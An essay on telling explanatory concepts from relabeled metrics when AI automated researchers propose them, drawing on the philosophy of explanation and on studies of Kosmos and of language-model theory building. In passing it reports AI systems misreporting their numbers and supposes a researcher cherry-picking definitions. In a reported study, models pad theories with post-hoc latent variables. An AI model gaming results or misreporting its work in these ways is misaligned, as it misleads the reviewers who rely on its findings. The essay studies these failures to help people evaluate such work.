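# Judging the concepts that automated researchers propose

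## What is being judged: concepts, metrics and names

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out several stages of research, such as proposing hypotheses, running analyses and writing up results, with little human help. These systems also propose concepts. A concept is a named general idea meant to group cases or explain results, such as a trait that some models have and others lack, or a mechanism behind a pattern in the data. Some of the proposed concepts explain something, but others are familiar calculations with more suggestive names, and a reader may struggle to tell them apart from the paper alone.

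A small example comes from human researchers' work on fairness in machine learning. Suppose a researcher computes the share of job applicants that a model selects from each of two groups, compares the shares, and calls the result "disparate impact", the name of a doctrine in American discrimination law. A difference in the shares does not show that the model discriminates unlawfully, because a court would also ask whether the employer could justify the selection practice, which the formula leaves out. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a literature in which words like "fairness" and "opportunity" stand for simple statistics of this kind. They write that researchers stop noticing the difference between the statistics and what the words ordinarily mean, and that policymakers misjudge how easy it is to build ethical aims into a model.

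The comparison of selection rates is a metric, meaning a defined, repeatable calculation that turns data into a number. Calling it disparate impact is relabeling, which means giving a metric or an existing concept a new name that suggests more than anyone has shown.

### Constructs, indicators and metrics

Measurement specialists have terms for the difference between a number and the property it is named after. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people judge research software, distinguishes constructs, indicators and metrics. A construct is an abstract property of interest. An indicator is an observable signal that people believe goes with the construct. A metric is the computation that gives the indicator a value.

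A restaurant's quality, for example, is a construct, since nobody can observe it directly. Diners' satisfaction with their meals is an indicator, and the average star rating on a review site over the past year is a metric. Even if the site computes that average correctly, it can be a poor guide to quality, because the owner's friends wrote half the reviews or because people were rating the view. The same holds for the stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, give to software projects. The star count is a perfectly good metric, as Malviya-Thakur and colleagues note, but counting more carefully cannot show whether stars indicate scientific impact.

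Relabeling skips the middle step of asking whether the metric indicates the construct. The author gives the metric the construct's name, and a reader who sees "fairness rose by four points" has to work out which metric rose.

### The sleep-inducing power of opium

The standard joke about names offered as explanations comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, which opened in Paris in 1673. In a mock examination, a panel of doctors asks a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. The doctors applaud and admit him to the profession.

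Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* sorts philosophers' complaints about this answer. If "has a dormitive virtue" only means that opium reliably puts people to sleep, the answer repeats the question. If it means that opium contains some further thing, the answer is no longer circular, but all anyone knows about that thing is that it causes sleep. Other critics object that the answer leaves out causal detail. A modern pharmacologist would say that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides the body makes and bind to receptors in the brain. Unlike the dormitive virtue, that account implies, for instance, that a drug that blocks those receptors should stop the effect, and such drugs exist.

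Powers of this sort are also easy to invent. Malebranche, a French philosopher of Molière's time whom Taylor quotes, complained that his colleagues gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening things. A list with one faculty per effect adds no information to the list of effects.

Still, Taylor gives the candidate's answer some credit because it directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers and their surroundings. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce went further, in a passage that the blog post *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009) reproduces. Peirce had once shared the general contempt for turning "puts people to sleep" into a noun, but while analyzing mathematical reasoning he found the same move in almost every step that helped. He still denied that the answer explains anything, but he thought it was sound as far as it goes,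 because something in the opium must account for the facts.

On that reading, a dormitive virtue is a placeholder for an explanation. Philosophers disagree about what explanation should replace it, but most of the harm comes earlier, when people cite the placeholder as if it were already the explanation.

### Wishful names in AI research

AI researchers were making this mistake decades before machines wrote papers. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized several of the field's bad habits, including what he called the "wishful mnemonic". Programmers name the parts of their programs, but the names don't change how the programs run. Paine (2009), in a column of the same title recommending the paper, explains a wishful mnemonic as a name for what the programmer would like the code to do, such as "understand", when the code does something more modest.

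McDermott proposed that a researcher who has called the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it does some part of understanding. The web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) sets McDermott's complaint about such names beside a difficulty raised by Philip Agre, a later critic of AI. A researcher with a new method and a new way of talking about it can seldom apply the method alone, and the existing methods it needs tend to lead the work back toward old mechanisms and vocabulary. So some real innovations look like nothing new, and a good story can accompany an empty one. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he criticized and guessed that other fields would turn out to have faults just as bad.

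Forty-two years later, Lipton and Steinhardt found the habit widespread in machine learning. They use "suggestive definition" for a technical term whose everyday meaning brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear", which name techniques, and "reading comprehension", which overstated what at least one dataset tested. A team they cite examined that dataset, which was built to test comprehension of news passages. A reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and only 2% required several sentences. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Simpler models also outperformed the complicated ones that earlier researchers had tried.

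Their other main complaint concerns overloaded terms, which are words with an exact technical meaning that an author uses loosely or for something else. The term "internal covariate shift" has this fault and others. Batch normalization is a technique for training neural networks, and its inventors attributed its success to reducing internal covariate shift, roughly the change during training in the distribution of a network's internal signals. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the inventors never said how to measure that change, so the term had only an intuition behind it, whereas the term in the fairness example at least had a metric. Statisticians were also already using "covariate shift" for a narrower situation, in which the inputs change while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays fixed. Some later work suggests that the explanation may be wrong, but other authors nonetheless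 repeated it as well-known fact.

The pair criticize their own work too. In an earlier paper, Steinhardt used a lack of "coverage" to explain why a system gave poor estimates of its own uncertainty, without defining the term. They do not want to ban suggestive language, and they praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for speculating at length about a parallel with sexual reproduction in a section marked "Motivation", where readers would be unlikely to mistake it for a finding. They also suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction or to get a system to work.

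### Conceptual rigor

More recent writers discuss these complaints under the heading of conceptual rigor. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers mostly equate rigor with correct methods, and that correct methods cannot make up for an unclear central construct. They ask researchers to state which construct they are studying, narrow it to an explicit definition that fits the study, and choose a term that will not mislead. Their example is "hallucination" in language models. Depending on the author, the term means output that is nonsensical, contains factual errors, includes material absent from the input, or includes material absent from the training data. Two papers can therefore report opposite trends in hallucination without contradicting each other. In ordinary use, the word also implies a perceiver having an experience, which is not part of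 any of these definitions.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, cites one study in which every benchmark examined had severe weaknesses in how it defined what it was measuring. One proxy that critics have questioned uses posts from a Reddit forum, where people ask whether they behaved badly, to represent ethics.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) argues that conceptual rigor can make clear what an author is asserting, on what assumptions, and how far the conclusion extends. This is a more modest goal than final definitions. Nguyen argues that words like "intelligence" and "understanding" do not work as "mass" and "charge" do in physics, and that people will keep revising them as systems change. Being clear sometimes requires more names. Researchers who disagree about whether language models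 are intelligent are often talking about different things, such as breadth of performance, planning ability or efficiency, and Nguyen suggests that the dispute would be easier to sort out if each had its own word.

### What changes when machines propose the concepts

Human researchers can make all of these mistakes too. Automated researchers mainly change the cost of defining and measuring concepts. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) observe that researchers used to be glad to have any workable measure of something like trust or uncertainty about economic policy. Now a language model can draft many plausible definitions of the same concept, each drawing the boundary in a slightly different place, and apply them to huge collections of text for very little money. Different definitions can support different conclusions, so the hard part becomes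 choosing among them, which takes theory and knowledge of the subject.

They compare this to the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists run thousands or millions of versions of a statistical analysis, and the profession had to work out how to constrain the choice among them. An automated researcher can search through definitions in the same way, keep the one that gives a striking result, and name it afterwards. Names take even less work to produce than definitions, and language models have already written finance papers around trading signals whose names they made up.

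Good prose has also lost some of its value as evidence. A human author with a half-formed idea often wrote a half-formed paragraph about it, and an attentive reviewer could take the hint. A language model can write an equally smooth paragraph about a sound concept and an empty one. (The hint was never very reliable. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising him, early in his doctorate, to add equations to a paper because reviewers tend to find them convincing.)

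Volume is another problem, and the firmest figures on it concern software. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues cite reports from Meta that the number of code changes per developer rose by half in a year while the amount of code in each change more than doubled, with AI agents responsible for most of the growth. Meta responded by building systems that approve low-risk changes automatically, so that human reviewers could concentrate on the rest. The number of research papers may not grow in the same way. But a similar increase in new concepts would probably be harder to handle, because reviewers can run code and have no comparable quick check for a concept.

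A concept is not suspect merely because a machine proposed it. Dell and Rambachan describe a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan in which a model learned to predict judges' decisions to detain defendants before trial from the defendants' mug shots. Much of the predictive signal matched no recorded characteristic or known facial feature. The researchers turned part of it into two new named features, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and both held up on data not used to find them. Dell and Rambachan argue that when hypotheses are tested on separate data in this way, it does not matter whether they came from an expert's hunch or a language model.

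A new name is also acceptable, since it saves repeating a long definition. The fault is drawing an inference that only the name supports. Suppose a paper defines an agent's "curiosity" as its error in predicting what will happen next, and reports that agents rewarded for curiosity explore more of a maze. Here the name is harmless shorthand. But if the paper goes on to say that such agents will get bored with things they cannot learn from, because curious animals do, the definition gives no reason to expect this. An agent facing pure noise would keep making prediction errors, and collecting its reward, indefinitely.

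Tests of a new concept should start with those that take the least effort. Restating the claim without the new name takes only careful reading, so it comes first. Whatever holds up must then outperform random substitutes and the measures that researchers already have. Experiments that intervene on the supposed cause and try the concept on new cases are worth running only after it passes these tests.

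## What makes a concept explanatory

A bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining how the bird came to look the way it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses this example to distinguish description from explanation. Philosophers disagree about what the difference is, but each of their main accounts suggests a question that a judge can ask the researcher who proposes a new concept.

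Suppose an automated researcher notices that some language models change their answers when someone rewords the question. It asks each model 1,000 yes-or-no questions in two wordings, computes the share on which the two answers agree, and calls that share the model's "conviction". In its paper, the researcher then explains one model's inconsistent answers by saying that the model lacks conviction.

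### Laws that entail the result

The modern discussion begins with the philosopher Carl Hempel. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, which must be testable and true and include at least one general law that the argument needs.

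Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for it. The mercury then rises because the heat reaches it, and it expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the laws of thermal expansion and the makeup of the thermometer could have predicted both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction.

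Hempel and Oppenheim wrote in "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948) that "explanatory power never resides in a concept", only in the laws in which the concept functions. Their example of a concept without laws is entelechy, a vital force that some biologists, called vitalists, cited to explain living things. Entelechies and gravitational fields are both invisible, but physicists can test statements about gravitational fields indirectly and have laws about their strength and about how objects move in them, while the vitalists had no such tests or laws for entelechies.

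A familiar idea can seem explanatory even when it fits opposite outcomes equally well. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that when a town has been heavily bombed, we can easily imagine why its morale collapsed, and just as easily why its people became defiant. Because we can sympathize with either reaction, our sympathy explains neither. We risk making the same mistake when we give psychological names to the traits of language models.

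A judge following Hempel would ask which law contains the concept and whether the result follows from that law. The only candidate law for conviction is that models with low conviction often change their answers when someone rewords the question. This is true by definition, so it adds nothing to the observation that the model changed its answers.

It seems fair to ask that a concept about trained models support a generalization that holds well beyond the cases that suggested it, but insisting on strict laws would be unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that philosophers have never agreed on what separates a law from an accidental truth, such as every member of a certain school board being bald. Biologists also explain a great deal with generalizations that have exceptions.

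A worse problem with entailment is that premises can entail a fact without explaining it. If a flagpole has height *h* and the sun is at an angle *θ* above the horizon, the length of the shadow is *s* = *h* / tan *θ*. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-meter pole casts a ten-meter shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. But someone can also use the same laws and true premises to deduce the height of the pole from the shadow, as *h* = *s* tan *θ*, and nobody thinks that the shadow explains why the pole is ten meters tall.

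The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a second kind of counterexample. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not the reason he does not get pregnant. A system that searches data for regularities can easily propose a concept that is an effect of what it supposedly explains, or one that appears in a true generalization but is irrelevant to the outcome.

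### What would have happened otherwise

Salmon first tried to repair Hempel's account with probabilities. A factor *C* is relevant to an outcome *B* in a population *A* if P(*B* | *A*, *C*) differs from P(*B* | *A*). Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without birth control pills, so the pills are irrelevant.

Statistical relevance is not enough to identify causes, however. Suppose *Y* causes both *X* and *Z*. Then *X* and *Z* are associated, but the association disappears among cases with the same value of *Y*. The same thing happens if *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z*. Changing *X* would change *Z* only in the second case, and we can't tell from these associations alone which case we are in.

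James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) builds an account of explanation around that difference. An explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward considers differences made by interventions, which change one variable from outside and leave the outcome's other causes as they were. Sawing the flagpole in half halves its shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole. The pills don't explain why Jones isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking them.

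This approach also works when the outcome depends on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* describes a radioactive source placed in a chamber for a fixed time. An atom decays, a Geiger counter releases poison, and a cat dies. Hempel's account of statistical explanation required the outcome to be probable, so it would rule out any explanation of the cat's death if the decay was unlikely. But it seems natural to count the source as part of the explanation, since the cat would have lived without it.

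On Woodward's account, a generalization can explain even if it has exceptions, as long as it holds under some range of interventions. For example, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it holds until the weight is too heavy. The account suits sciences that have few strict laws, such as the study of language models.

Conviction, the concept in the invented paper, is a poor explanation for consistent answers. The conviction score summarizes the answers, so it changes only when they do and can't be what causes them to change. Training on reworded questions could well raise the score, but then the training explains the consistent answers, and conviction is just another word for them.

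### Many results from few patterns

Philip Kitcher based his account of explanation on economy instead of causes. He argued that scientists explain by deriving descriptions of many phenomena, "using the same pattern of derivation again and again". Newton's mechanics is the standard example, because it covers both planets and falling bodies.

Kitcher's patterns are arguments with blanks, plus instructions for filling the blanks. One line of a pattern in genetics might read "organisms with two copies of *A* develop *P*", where *A* stands for a version of a gene and *P* for a trait, such as sickle cell anemia. A body of science is better unified if it derives more conclusions from fewer patterns and if the patterns are stringent, meaning they tightly restrict what counts as an instance.

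Idle names fail the test of stringency. "It does this because it has the power to do this" is a single pattern that covers everything that has ever happened, but it would cover any other outcome equally well. Mendel's pattern for a dominant gene version *A* and a recessive one *a* is more stringent. Each parent passes on one of its two copies with equal probability. If both parents are *Aa*, a quarter of the offspring are *aa* on average, so the dominant trait outnumbers the recessive one by three to one. If one parent is *Aa* and the other *aa*, the expected ratio is one to one. A breeder who kept finding five to one in either cross would have reason to doubt that the pattern applied.

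Kitcher thought unification could also handle the flagpole. We already explain the dimensions of objects by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives dimensions from shadows would give no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose many, since plenty of objects cast no useful shadow.

The reply does not work everywhere. The philosopher Eric Barnes objected that Newton's laws let an astronomer derive the planets' future motions from their present ones, or the reverse, with the same sort of premises. The two sets of derivations are equally unified, yet we ordinarily take the present to explain the future. So unification counts in a concept's favor, but it is a poor guide to what causes what.

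To apply Kitcher's standard, a judge can ask how many different results the concept helps to derive and which results it rules out. The conviction score covers only the result that suggested it. It would do much better by this standard if it also predicted which models give in when a user objects and which reverse themselves late in a long conversation.

### Parts and activities

Another group of philosophers, the mechanists, want to know how the result comes about. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. For example, one neuron signals another by releasing molecules that cross a small gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, which changes that cell's voltage.

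Naming things that are physically present is not enough to explain an event. In his later work, Salmon held that we explain an event by tracing the continuous processes that lead to it, such as the paths of two billiard balls before they collide. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a cue ball carries a smudge of chalk as well as momentum, and that Salmon's account gives no reason to cite only the momentum. In his later work, Craver deals with this by using experimental interventions to decide what counts. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the overall behavior and setting off the behavior changes what the part does.

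Craver calls words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" filler terms when they indicate that something plays a role without describing what it is or how it works. Like McDermott's UNDERSTAND, they do harm only when nobody notices that the description is missing.

Here, explaining a result means identifying which parts produce it and what each one does. The invented paper doesn't identify any part of a model, so "conviction" is at best a filler term.

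### Carnap's criteria for a new concept

Rudolf Carnap's standards apply to the concept itself, before anyone uses it in an explanation. He used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) discusses his stock example, the everyday concept of a fish. That concept serves fishmongers well, but biologists replaced it with a narrower one that Carnap called "piscis", roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water.

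Carnap judged replacement concepts by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most uses, but it can exclude some cases the old one covered, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. Its rules of use should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning scientists can use it to state many laws or generalizations. It should also be simple, though simplicity matters mainly for choosing between candidates that do well on the other three.

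Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, shows that an exact definition is not enough, using the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 meters. Any two people with stopwatches would get nearly the same number, but it would have almost nothing to do with intelligence.

Exactness can be very valuable. Scientists often say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but Hempel showed that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap traced the problem to a confusion between two ideas. Evidence *E* may make a hypothesis *H* likely, so that P(*H* | *E*) exceeds some threshold, or it may only make *H* more likely than before, so that P(*H* | *E*) exceeds P(*H*). A test that raises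 the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease only in the second sense if the threshold is one half. Once Carnap separated the two ideas, the absurd result no longer followed, and his definitions connected confirmation with the rest of probability theory.

A relabeled metric is usually exact but explains little. Hempel's example was "hage", a person's height in millimeters multiplied by their age in years. A 40-year-old who is 1,700 millimeters tall has a hage of 68,000, but hage appears in no interesting law. Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, a set of lecture notes on Hempel's argument, explains that hage has what he called "empirical import", since observation settles when the term applies. It lacks "systematic import", the connections to other concepts that make a term useful in a theory.

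A metric can be exact without being fruitful. An author can make it exact just by writing down a formula, but it is fruitful only if other things in the world vary with it, and a new name has no effect on that. The conviction score also has a problem with similarity, because a model that answers "yes" to every question, however worded, gets a perfect score.

Fruitfulness is harder to judge than exactness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* notes that Carnap never said how to count generalizations, even though trivial changes can turn any one of them into infinitely many. An automated researcher could easily generate many such variants, so a judge should count only those that lead to different expectations. Chen adds that only later science can show whether a definition was fruitful, so any early judgment is a prediction.

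P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. *Explication or Amelioration?* (Queloz, 2026) argues that Carnap's account is biased towards exactness. Strawson's complaint is more useful for judging machine-proposed concepts. For example, showing that a model's agreement score is 62% answers a clear question, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted to know whether the model believes its answers.

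### Arguments for asking less

Bas van Fraassen, who developed constructive empiricism, thinks that scientists can accept a theory without believing that its unobservable parts exist. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply his view to machine learning in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. A theory has to be useful and empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with the observable facts. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit to working with it and revising it.

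There is a good argument for this restraint. Two theories that agree about everything observable will pass and fail the same experiments, so believing that one of them also has the hidden machinery right can never lead to a better prediction. Van Fraassen thought, too, that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and why. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he tells a story about a man who built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would fall on a particular part of a terrace. In that setting, the shadow does seem to help explain the height. (One can answer that the man's plan explains it, and the plan came before the shadow.)

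Müller and colleagues propose building a simple, readable model that reproduces a neural network's decisions on every recorded case, and revising it whenever a new case disagrees. Their running example is a network that predicts whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, has reached a target age. They do not claim that the network follows the same rules as the simple model, which is sensible if nobody can check. But a list of past inputs and outputs would also agree with every recorded case, so most of the simple model's value comes from other qualities, such as being compact and easy to understand.

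Even on van Fraassen's view, renaming a measure gains little. Calling an agreement rate "conviction" doesn't make it fit the data any better, because the number is the same, so the new name would have to be more useful in some other way. The name may also lead readers to infer that the model holds firm when a user objects. His view doesn't excuse that inference, because whether a model holds firm is observable, and a theory that gets it wrong is not empirically adequate.

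Other philosophers defend explanations that cite a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Gilbert Ryle's example in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is a pane of glass that breaks when a stone hits it. Adding that the glass was brittle is informative, because a tougher pane would have survived the same stone, and this one would also have shattered if hit with a hammer or twisted. On this defense, even the dormitive virtue conveys a little, since it implies that another dose would probably have the same effect.

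A disposition explains more the further it extends beyond the case that prompted it. Brittleness covers being hit by a stone, hit with a hammer or twisted, while the conviction score so far covers only rewording. Hempel and Oppenheim similarly accepted, in principle, that motives can explain actions, but they noticed how readily people pick a motive after the event. They required that the motive be testable and that general laws connect it with the action. The same two requirements work well for traits that researchers attribute to language models.

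The history of the gene concept is a reason not to demand a mechanism too soon. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately left open what genes were made of. Four years later Alfred Sturtevant, a student in Thomas Hunt Morgan's fruit fly laboratory, worked out the order of six genes along a chromosome from how often pairs of traits became separated in inheritance. In his 1934 Nobel lecture, Morgan said that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference to their experiments. Hempel and Oppenheim listed gene theory among their examples of explanatory theories in 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

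In 1913, a judge who insisted on parts and activities would have wrongly rejected the gene, which already did well by the other standards. Breeders could choose a cross and predict the ratio of traits in the offspring, and the same reasoning applied to peas and flies. The concept had also led to results that weren't part of its definition, such as Sturtevant's map. Entelechy, a placeholder from the same years, had produced nothing comparable. So it seems fair to accept a new concept without a mechanism for a while, if its author admits the gap and the concept is useful in the meantime.

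### When the standards disagree

Good concepts can also pass one of these tests and fail another. Michael Scriven's example of a cause that unifies nothing is a knee that bumps a desk and tips over an inkwell. The bump explains the spill, and we can say what would have happened without it, but someone who gives this explanation cites no law and explains only one spill. Hempel replied that anyone who says the bump "caused" the spill is tacitly committed to some law connecting knees and inkwells. That may be true, but people seem able to give and understand the explanation without knowing the law. Similarly, an automated researcher that traces one model's odd scores to a typo in the grading script has found a real cause, but not one that needs a name.

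The periodic table unified many facts about the elements without identifying their cause. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight in 1869, saw that their properties recurred, and used the gaps to predict undiscovered elements, including gallium, which chemists discovered in 1875. Nobody yet knew about electrons or nuclei, and atomic weight turned out not to be the cause of the pattern. Isotopes of an element differ in weight but behave almost identically in most chemical reactions, so it would have been wrong to infer from the table that changing an element's weight would change its chemistry.

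More mechanical detail does not always make an explanation better. Salmon seems to have thought that the ideal gas law does not explain a gas's pressure, because it does not trace any continuous process. But nobody could trace the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a complete trace would leave out the fact that countless other arrangements of the molecules would have led to the same pressure. Temperature and volume capture that fact better than a list of paths does. A high-level concept for describing a neural network may be worth having for the same reason.

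Empty concepts tend to fail every standard, so disagreements between the standards matter mostly for concepts that have some content. The judge should hold the authors of those concepts to the standard that fits what they claim. If the paper on conviction claims only that the score groups models usefully, its author should show several other results that vary with the score. A claim that raising conviction would make a model more reliable needs evidence about what happens to reliability when conviction is raised. An author who calls conviction a mechanism should be able to name its parts.

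| Standard | Question for the author | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel: laws that entail the result | Which generalization contains the concept, and does the result follow from it? | The generalization is true by definition, or the concept does no work in it |
| Woodward: what would have happened otherwise | How would the result have differed if this had been different? | The only way to change the concept's value is to change the result |
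| Kitcher: many results from few patterns | Which other results follow from the same pattern, and which does it rule out? | The pattern fits any result, or only the one that suggested it |
| Craver: parts and activities | Which parts do what to produce the result? | A word such as "encodes" covers a gap that the author does not admit |
| Carnap: a good explication | Is the concept close to the old idea, exact, fruitful and simple? | The formula is exact, but no further generalization uses it |
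| Van Fraassen: empirical adequacy and use | Does the account fit everything observable, and what is it useful for? | The new name adds neither fit nor usefulness to the metric |

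## How machine-proposed concepts and theories have fared so far

Nobody seems to have counted how many of a large set of machine-proposed concepts turned out to explain anything. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the statements, theories and papers that AI systems produce. Based on these studies, a judge should expect the calculations behind a new concept to be right more often than the interpretation, although some systems also misreport their numbers. The judge should also give little weight to how thorough the theory looks.

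### Calculations and interpretations

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad research goal, spends up to 12 hours analyzing data and reading the literature, and then writes reports. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports, using their own analysis or the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of the statements from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature, and only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation.

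The only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. The figure for interpretations therefore comes from just 19 statements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. It is still the closest we have to a starting estimate for a machine-proposed concept, because naming a trait or a mechanism is a kind of interpretation. The estimate may be too high, since an accurate statement can still contain a name that explains nothing. Many of the authors work for the company that makes Kosmos, and all the runs they describe are in data-rich natural sciences, such as genetics, neuroscience and materials science.

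Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to "invent unorthodox quantitative metrics", which are often statistically sound but can be obscure and hard to interpret. They think its weak interpretations probably come from treating statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Experts need a long time to sort the good claims from the bad, because an average report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each.

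### Two proposals that experts took up

Kosmos has also proposed a metric and a mechanism that its scientific collaborators found worth pursuing. The metric came from a study of neurons from ten people with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers had arranged small pools of neurons along an inferred timeline that closely follows the buildup of tau, the protein that forms tangles in the disease. Kosmos chose ten proteins from the extracellular matrix, the material around cells, averaged their abundance, and looked for the point on the timeline where the trend in that average changed. A line with a bend at 0.58 fitted the data better than a straight one (*p* = 0.017), which placed the change slightly after the neurons became tau-positive at around 0.5.

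"Composite score" is a fair name for an average of ten proteins. But Mitchener and colleagues later call its decline "ECM failure", and when they find a similar decline in a second dataset, they suggest that it may be an adaptation to tau. Failure and adaptation are very different processes in a cell, and the score does not distinguish between them. The second dataset compares only neurons with and without tangles, so it supports the decline but not its timing.

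The mechanism Kosmos proposed is more impressive. In data from aging mice, it found that a gene for a flippase, an enzyme that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane, became less active in neurons from a vulnerable brain region. It checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them declined too. Kosmos proposed that one of these fats then ends up on the outside of the neuron, where it signals immune cells called microglia to eat the cell. The microglia genes that respond to this signal had become more active. The collaborators found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a comparable trend in human tissue from an early stage of Alzheimer's disease.

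This proposal does well by Craver's standard, since it identifies the parts and what each one does, and biologists already knew about the signal. It does less well by Woodward's, because these checks all compare gene activity, and none changes the level of flippases to see whether microglia then eat more or fewer neurons.

### Theories with more hidden variables

Language models can also write theories that experts prefer to those of human researchers, without predicting much better. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models, counting some models more than once under different settings. The task used a large collection of academic papers, some of which discussed racial or gender inequality, and 13 features of each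 paper, such as its field, its number of authors and the estimated share of them who were women.

Participants chose the five features they thought would best predict whether a paper discussed racial inequality, and the three pairs of features they thought would matter most in combination. They also said whether each choice would make such discussion more or less likely, wrote an explanation, and drew a causal diagram for the single features. They did the same for gender inequality. Then they saw which features a machine-learning analysis had selected, and could revise their theories.

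The scoring rule works out to (*r* − *w*) / *k*, where *k* is the number of features a person chooses, *r* is how many of those the analysis also picked out with the same direction, and *w* is how many it picked out with the opposite direction. Someone who chooses five features, gets three right and reverses one scores (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. Random guessing scores zero on average. For the pooled scores, Li and colleagues averaged each group's predictions and then scored the average.

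| Task | People, average | Models, average | People, pooled | Models, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The models did far better than people on pairs of features for race. They scored 0.400, which means that the average model made 1.2 more right choices than reversed ones out of three, compared with about 0.4 more for the average person. The models' theories therefore have some substance. On pairs for gender, though, neither group did better than chance.

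The models' theories were also more elaborate. Before anyone saw the results, the models' diagrams contained an average of 5.2 latent variables for race and 5.5 for gender, while people's diagrams contained 2.2 and 1.9. A latent variable, such as "salience" or "perceived legitimacy", is anything in the diagram other than the outcome and the 13 features. The coding instructions included "invented concepts, or renamed theoretical constructs", so the count includes both useful concepts and relabeled ones.

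Two professors who did not know who had written each theory rated samples of 160 and 80 theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated all 784. They scored clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness, and clearly preferred the models' theories. GPT-5.5 tended to rate the models' theories higher if they had more latent variables, causal paths or words, but none of these features was clearly related to accuracy, for models or for people. Li and colleagues call the extra complexity "in part ornamental". Judges should therefore give a theory no credit for the number of constructs it names, and should ask what each one adds to the predictions.

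The way the models revised their theories is another reason for caution. People changed their explanations more when their predictions had been worse. The models made larger changes overall, but the size of those changes had little to do with how wrong their predictions had been. Their diagrams also grew after they saw the results, to 6.7 latent variables for race and 7.3 for gender, while people's stayed at about two. Since it's easy to add a latent variable to explain a known result, a judge should find out which constructs the author proposed before seeing the results.

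Agreement among several language models on a concept is also weak evidence for it. When Li and colleagues grouped the explanations by meaning, at least 92% of the models' explanations fell into a single cluster in every condition, compared with 10% to 32% of people's. People's mistakes varied more, which helps explain why pooling improved their predictions so much on single features.

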